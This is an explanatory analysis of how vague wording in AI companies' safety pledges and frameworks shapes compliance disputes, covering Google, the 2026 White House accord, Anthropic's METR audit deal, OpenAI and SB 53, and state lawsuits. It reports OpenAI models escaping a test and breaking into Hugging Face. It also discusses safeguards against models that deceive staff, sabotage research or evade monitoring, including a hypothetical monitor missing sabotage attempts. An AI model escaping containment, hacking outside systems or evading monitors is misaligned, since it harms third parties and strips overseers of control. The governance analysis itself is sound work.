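Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as its most intelligent model, so it could hardly deny that the model was new and significant. It labelled the model "experimental", but paying subscribers could use it that day and free users within a week. Google published no safety report with the release. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety and would publish a model card once the model was generally available.

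Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, which by its own account was earlier than required. The model became generally available on 17 June. The model card was 22 days late if "release" means the day the public could start using the model, but 62 days early if it means general availability.

The critics' reading is better than Google's because the risks of a model depend on who can use it and what they can do with it, and the label "experimental" changes neither. Google could also have published a short preliminary card in March, since it had already done the tests. Its reading still has some merit, because software companies often let users try unfinished versions, and a safety report on a model that is still changing can be out of date by the time the final version appears. The commitment doesn't define "public release", and nobody had the authority to settle the question.

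Critics objected to the April card's timing and also found it thin. It didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's own policy on severe risks. The commitment lists topics without specifying how much detail each requires, so Google could satisfy the word "report" with six pages.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The Seoul pledge is the weaker of the two texts, because it requires transparency but sets no date for reporting on an individual model. The politicians had a reason to cite it, since their own government had organised the pledge.

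OpenAI took advantage of a different word that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". A few definitions in the pledge could have made both disputes much shorter. California's SB 53, for example, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That definition would defeat most of Google's argument, although a company could still try to describe a public experiment as an evaluation.

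### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge at the White House. It has circulated under two names, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The first name is a little misleading. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

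A source quoted by Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, said that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began to think about the pledge at a state dinner the week before. He then drafted it, according to reports relayed by Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. If this is right, one of the companies the pledge was meant to bind wrote it, and six competitors agreed to it in about a week. They would probably have needed much longer to agree on a common limit for risk. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign even this text.

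The two-page accord describes four layers of control, and Mascellino (2026) summarises each in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord originally set no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in December, and Stan lists them.

| Layer | First step and date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How much risk the controls may let through |
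| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that problems are fixed | Form the team by 31 December | Whether it can stop a release |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December | What "independent" means, and when the audit has to be finished |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three | "Aim to hold" a meeting by 31 January | What the committee must do if it hears of a failure |

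The first layer is the most specific about dangers. It mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and includes a request that companies ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents of this kind. A breach of this part would be fairly easy to recognise, at least if the company reported it.

The verb is less firm in Mascellino's summary, which says that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish the four layers. "Should" can describe good practice without quite promising to follow it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) uses "would" for the same steps. Mascellino also reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they later become law. A company that fell short could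 still point to "should" and call the layers a recommendation, although it is natural to read the commitment as a promise.

The word "independent" matters more, because the auditor is the only outsider in the scheme. A firm that earns most of its income from the company it audits might call itself independent, and so might a non-profit that takes no money from the industry. The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, calls for rules for the audits and argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". The writer's profession would benefit from such rules, but the worry is reasonable, since a company that chooses and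 pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

The December dates make this slightly worse, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the controls it will audit. The auditor might help write good standards in that month, but it might also agree on a fee and a scope of work before anyone knows what would count as a failure.

The auditor reports to the board's committee, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness. Researchers who want to score the accord will again have to rely on what the companies choose to reveal.

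### Who would enforce it

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and he soon created a body to do so. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force started work in mid-October, told the companies to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

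The accord therefore has an overseer, which the 2023 commitments lacked, and it has already got the companies to accept dates. But the pledges remain voluntary, and a warning that failure "will not be tolerated" doesn't specify the consequences for a company that fails. The task force could become the outside interpreter that most joint pledges lack if it starts to rule on whether an auditor is independent enough, but it could also accept whatever the companies tell it.

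Supporters and critics mostly agree on what the text contains but disagree about its purpose. Zuckerberg said that "this is a start" and that the companies would do more later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a path to self-regulation and calls the framework "in many ways a positive step", but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. On this view, a loose text lets companies try out different audits now, and legislators can later copy what works. The accord allows for this, suggesting that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

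Critics expect little from the pact because of the same open terms. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. He quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, also sounded unconvinced that the accord had settled much, saying after the meeting that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

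The supporters' argument depends on someone learning from the experiment. If the audits stay confidential, legislators will find out which companies hired an auditor but not which audits found problems. The critics' argument also has a gap. Congress had not agreed on a law, so the realistic alternative in September 2026 was probably no federal commitment.

### What Anthropic allowed METR to do

Sixteen days after the signing, Anthropic showed how a company could give the word "independent" some content. It announced an arrangement with METR, whose terms Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes:

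- METR's team gets access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, including company hardware, office space and internal tools. Six people had joined by October.
- METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions, but only in categories set in advance.
- METR may state publicly whether it thinks that a redaction was justified.

Suppose METR discovers that Anthropic's monitoring misses one in five attempts by a model to sabotage its work. METR could publish this even if Anthropic disagreed. Anthropic might remove the explanation of how the attempts escape notice, arguing that it would help attackers. METR could then tell readers that it considered the redaction excessive. Readers still wouldn't know what was removed, but they would know about the dispute, which an ordinary confidential audit wouldn't reveal.

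Neely points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into the redaction categories. METR can only publish its view, and cannot delay a model it considers dangerous. But the arrangement goes further than the procedural review in Anthropic's own policy, because METR assesses the risk itself. Anthropic wants several evaluators to have this kind of access eventually, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, already reviews the biological part of its risk reports.

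The accord may have had little to do with this. Anthropic and METR had worked together for years, and they are unlikely to have both agreed on access, publication and redaction rights and brought in six people within sixteen days of the ceremony.

The other five signatories have accepted the same December and January dates as Anthropic, all of which were still in the future when the administration published them. They start from different positions. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, so the fourth layer requires little new from the company. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and the promises about training and deploying frontier models cover only a small part of its business. SpaceX has more to build, since SaferAI found in 2025 that xAI's framework had many of the weaknesses an auditor is supposed to catch.

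By February 2027 a tracker will be able to count how many of the six companies hired an auditor on time. Each company that did will get one point, whether it gave its auditor a desk, full access and the right to publish or hired a consultancy for two weeks under a confidentiality agreement.

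## Compliance disputes over OpenAI's safety framework

None of the joint pledges gives anyone the power to punish a company for breaking them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows the state to penalize a company that violates its own safety framework. Critics accused OpenAI of ignoring its own rules in three disputes that year, and each dispute depended partly on how to interpret a few words OpenAI had written.

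### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The law's core provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use.

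The law specifies which subjects a company's safety framework must cover but lets the company decide the content. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could probably comply by describing a policy of rarely using them.

Other provisions affect how much the company's choice of words matters:

- A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. If the change is "material", it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval.
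- When it releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results.
- It may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it is following its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- The state attorney general enforces the law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

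The good-faith exemption covers statements but not conduct. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework might avoid a penalty for saying it had complied, but could still be penalized for not complying.

California's legislature had tried a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

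Like SB 53, SB 1047 would have required companies to write and follow a safety protocol, but its duty of care did not depend on what the company had written. A company with a loose protocol would still have had to persuade a court that it had behaved reasonably. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) keep some of this idea by acknowledging that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but that statement carries no penalty.

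### February 2026: are two conditions needed, or one?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A table in the framework lists each capability threshold, the associated risk, and the safeguards the company should apply. The entry for High cybersecurity capability requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and refers to Appendix C.2 for details.

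These safeguards are meant to stop a model that works against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the sentence as covering any model with High cybersecurity capability that OpenAI uses widely inside the company. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place and might therefore have violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

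OpenAI had already offered a different reading in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. In a note, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

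Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the criteria did not "look ambiguous" to him. Model Republic, in an article giving the Midas Project's own account, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

This is ambiguity in the narrow sense, because the two sides disagree about whether one condition is enough or both are necessary. Other parts of the framework help show which reading is better.

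| Part of the framework | Reading it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence on safeguards | Midas Project | It is limited to large-scale internal deployment but doesn't mention autonomy |
| The description of the risk, in the next column | OpenAI | The part about models evading OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
| A separate table entry on long-range autonomy | Midas Project, slightly | It already calls for a misalignment report on models with High capability in any category, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it also required autonomy |
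| Appendix C.2, on how to meet the standard | Midas Project | Showing that a model can't act autonomously is one way to meet it |

OpenAI's reading has some logic. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and one of the risks listed beside them is that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and other controls. If only an autonomous model could do that, the safeguards would serve little purpose for other models.

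But the appendix is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. If a company can satisfy a requirement by proving that its model lacks autonomy, the requirement must apply before anyone has settled whether the model has autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy only by producing evidence for it in a safeguards report, which OpenAI's reading did not require.

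OpenAI's evidence about its new model's capacity for long-range autonomy might not have been good enough. The company acknowledged that it had no "robust evaluations" for this and was relying on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, together with expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the new model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

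OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity capability, but applied the High safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule this out. It couldn't firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, yet it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the misalignment safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply those safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

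The Midas Project's reading is therefore the better one, though OpenAI's is not absurd. OpenAI's position is weaker because it noticed the problem before the release. Under SB 53, it could have corrected the sentence and published a short justification. The note in the system card explained what OpenAI had meant but left the disputed sentence in force.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so nobody with authority over OpenAI has publicly said which reading is correct.

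### July 2026: when does a model become "Critical"?

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Critics asked whether the incident meant that OpenAI had reached "Critical", the highest threshold in its safety framework, at which it had promised to "halt further development" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

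A model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

1. With the help of tools but no human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a "plain reading" suggested that the models had crossed the threshold. The models had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left OpenAI room to disagree. That phrase might require a model to find flaws of every severity, including the most serious, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. It was unclear whether the flaws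 in this incident were that serious.

The first route contains other open terms. OpenAI could argue that its own test environment and one outside company are not "many" systems, or that a platform for sharing AI models is not "critical" in the way a power grid is.

None of these arguments rules out the second route, which does not mention severity or the number of systems. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, which looks like a high-level goal, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack was "novel" and whether the targets were "hardened". It would be harder to argue that its own test environment was not hardened, since OpenAI had presumably built it to contain capable models. The framework also gives attacks on "OpenAI infrastructure" as an example of the harm that Critical models could cause.

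The promise to halt was ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that it would stop development until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this wording would let the company resume once it had written down the safeguards, even if it had not put them in place. Another passage in the framework rules this out by requiring Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development. But neither passage specifies whether a halt covers only the model that crossed the threshold or also its successors.

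When Fortune asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was conducting a review. In August, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had met the High threshold but not the Critical one. This was OpenAI's own assessment, and Sol was one of the two models involved.

The incident also revived the February dispute. Even if OpenAI was right that the misalignment safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy, a model that had planned and carried out an attack over several days seemed to have that autonomy. "So where are the safeguards now", Johnston asked. OpenAI might answer that the safeguards also apply only to models in "large-scale internal deployment", and that a model in a test does not meet that condition. Still, OpenAI's February interpretation gave its critics a clearer test to apply in July.

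### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and adding stronger monitoring during development. It also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error.

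The pause set OpenAI back in a close race, but it is hard to compare with the company's old promise. OpenAI had promised to halt until it met a condition, but it announced a pause of fixed length that covered part of its training. Whether the pause satisfied that promise depends on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then and what other work on Astra continued.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI predicted that it would update its rules before any model became Critical. The company was still rewriting them when it said that Astra might have reached that threshold. This is a common risk of deferred specification. A company expects to work out the missing details calmly and in advance, but may end up doing so when a valuable model is nearly ready for release.

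OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and rated it Critical. OpenAI could have argued about severity levels again, so the rating is evidence that companies don't always choose the convenient reading of their own thresholds. But the rating no longer prevented a release. Once a company can comply by specifying and adopting safeguards that it considers sufficient, the label restricts it much less than the words "halt further development" suggest.

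In a slightly shorter but broader interruption that followed, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November it announced that frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also introduced a review before each step from research to staff use to public release, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. These measures are more definite than "appropriate safeguards", but they still leave the main term open because OpenAI decides whether a safety case is good enough.

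### September 2026: the missing risk tiers

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the document that SB 53 requires. As of September, the older Preparedness Framework also remained in force as a statement of OpenAI's own approach.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times by not following its new safety framework. The framework sorts models into three risk tiers and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had not published tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had instead assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

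OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements.

The wording of the newer document gives OpenAI some defences. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and it never defined any for harmful manipulation, so it could hardly have assigned one there. The missing cybersecurity tier also matters less than it seems, because the description of Tier 3 is almost identical to the Critical threshold, down to the phrase "of all severity levels". Anyone who knew that Astra was Critical could therefore work out its tier.

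The accusation is much stronger on loss of control. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI assessed Astra for catastrophic loss-of-control risk under this framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the time of the release. If it did not, it has to explain why an assessment it said it was carrying out was not "appropriate and practicable" for its most capable model, weeks after other OpenAI models had escaped from a test.

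OpenAI might reply that its system cards gave the same information under different headings. SB 53 allows this, since a company can publish its summaries as part of a larger document and the law doesn't mention tiers. A regulator would then have to compare the system cards with the framework, which is manageable. This dispute is easier to resolve than the one in February because it depends mainly on whether certain information exists and whether OpenAI published it.

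### California's response

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, had sued OpenAI under the law. The office does not comment on investigations, so one could be under way. The public record therefore includes critics' interpretations of the law but not the attorney general's.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but defines these narrowly. Under one heading, for example, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This precise definition excluded the incident, whereas a vaguer standard such as "serious loss of control" might have included it.

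OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and later asked California to strengthen the law. In September, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, joined the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois in urging companies to agree on a common framework for the pace of development. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for companies to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. This would address two weaknesses of SB 53, which lets each company write its own rules and does not require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows them.

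### Why the law may reward vaguer promises

Suppose two companies release the same model with the same safeguards. One promised not to release a model that fails a certain test more than half the time, and this model fails 60% of the time. The other promised to take "appropriate measures" based on its test results. Under SB 53, only the first company has clearly broken its framework, although both took the same risk. A lawyer who wanted to protect the first company would advise it to write vaguer commitments, like the second company's.

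Model Republic describes two cases that show the difference in practice. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%. Because the promise included a figure, outsiders could spot the apparent breach immediately and see how close the later model was to the limit.

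Google, by contrast, had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, then added that it had run further tests. The increase looks "material" on any ordinary reading, but critics had to argue about whether it was, as well as about which model was running.

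The way companies divide their commitments between documents is further evidence that legal risk affects their wording. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy it. According to Model Republic, this document is much thinner than Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Similarly, OpenAI's two frameworks describe the most dangerous cyber capabilities in nearly the same terms, but only the voluntary one includes the promise to "halt further development". The one that OpenAI designated under SB 53 instead provides for "appropriate" safeguards and rules out deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels.

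Some of this has an innocent explanation. SB 53 requires a description of ten subjects, and the EU has its own list, so a company's lawyers might want a document that follows those lists and does not change every time researchers revise their methods. OpenAI also said that its voluntary framework goes beyond current legal requirements in some situations. Both companies left their more detailed documents online, so the public still has the information, but regulators may no longer have clear power to enforce the more demanding promises.

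Some of that power may remain. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers any statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. If OpenAI had advertised a promise to halt development while privately planning to ignore it, the attorney general could argue that this was misleading even though the promise was in a voluntary document. OpenAI has also written that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which a regulator could cite as a reason to read them together.

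The fines alone seem too small to explain much drafting behaviour. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, or about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Model Republic cites. If a company expected a 10% chance of breaking a promise and a 50% chance of then facing the full $1 million penalty, its expected fine would be $50,000. Delaying a major release by a few days would probably cost far more, so the fine does little to deter a breach either. Companies still have a reason to write vaguely, because vague wording costs almost nothing and a finding that a company had broken California law could damage its reputation and help others suing it.

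According to Model Republic, the policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of prescribed content as a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. The law has also already produced some accountability. Without the duty to follow a published framework, the February dispute would have been about a broken promise, which OpenAI could have ignored more easily. But the experts who write a standard do not have to work for the company it binds. In US financial reporting, a specialist board writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies do not write the rules that auditors check them against.

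### Vague praise and unclear contracts

Two older doctrines in American law affect whether vagueness pays, and they push in opposite directions.

"Puffery" is praise so general that a reasonable person would not rely on it, and courts usually do not allow anyone to sue over it. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a misleading claim of fact when the chain used it alongside specific comparisons with a rival's sauce and dough. The rival still lost because it had not shown that the claim influenced customers.

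The doctrine also applies to statements about rules and compliance. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its commitment to following regulations and was later found to have seriously violated them. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the company's statements were too generic for investors to rely on. By the same logic, "we take safety seriously" would provide almost no basis for a lawsuit, unlike a claim that can be proved false, such as "an outside laboratory tested this model for biological risks in May."

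The puffery doctrine gives companies another reason to be vague, because specific safety claims are easier to sue over. But state consumer protection laws can be broader than the rules in investor lawsuits. An attorney general often doesn't have to prove that a particular customer relied on a statement, and can base a case on the overall impression the company created.

The second doctrine comes from contract law. If a term is still unclear after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation, the court can read it against the party that drafted it. California's civil code includes this rule. The drafter was best able to prevent the ambiguity, and the rule stops it from benefiting from it. Courts apply the rule most readily to standard contracts, such as insurance policies, which customers can't negotiate.

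If a court applied this approach to the February dispute, OpenAI would probably lose, because it wrote the sentence, admitted that it was ambiguous and then relied on the reading that required less of it. But a safety framework is not a contract, and no other party accepted its terms. OpenAI could also argue that the state should not penalise a company under an unclear rule, since courts often resolve doubts about penal laws in the defendant's favour. That argument is weaker than usual because a company can't easily complain that it lacked fair warning of a rule it wrote.

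Even if courts did read frameworks against the companies that wrote them, the rule would mainly help where a text has two plausible meanings. It would do much less against phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable", which openly give the company a choice. Drafters might respond by replacing ambiguous promises with clear statements that the company will use its own discretion. That would make the company's position clearer to readers but would not give them a firmer commitment.

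### Eight states go to court

The first major test of OpenAI's safety claims may come from outside California, under older laws. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts.

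Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. Most of the examples concern how ChatGPT affects users, such as by giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging suicide. The suits also discuss agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

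Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a further accusation, that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said a review of its misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

These suits test whether a company's general assurances about safety are claims of fact or puffery, and the answer could differ for each assurance. The plaintiffs do not ask a court to interpret SB 53 or OpenAI's framework. The arguments in this table are illustrative and do not come from the court filings.

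| What OpenAI claimed or promised | Possible defence | Possible answer from a state |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | This is general praise | OpenAI knew that users relied on it for medical questions and that some answers were dangerous |
| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | "Adequate" is an opinion | OpenAI skipped or shortened particular tests |
| OpenAI would devote more of its computing power to safety research | This was a plan, and plans change | OpenAI never intended to keep the promise, or kept citing it after dropping it |
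| The app is suitable from the age of 12 or 13 | The age rating is only a broad guide | OpenAI knew of serious harm to users of that age |

The promise on computing power most resembles a safety commitment. In 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling much more capable AI. A figure this specific is hard to dismiss as puffery. But a state would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and probably few of them chose ChatGPT because of OpenAI's research budget.

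If the states win their claims about "adequate" testing, companies will have to consider how a judge would read that word before they use it in public. They might respond by testing more thoroughly or by making fewer claims. A victory based only on harm to children would have much less bearing on promises to control catastrophic risk. Courts could also reach conflicting answers, because Florida filed a similar suit in June and nine state courts may now consider many of the same questions in parallel.

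The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Researchers do not agree on what such a demonstration would involve. If a court granted this request without defining the test, OpenAI would again have to follow a rule whose central term is undefined, but this time a judge would decide whether it had complied.
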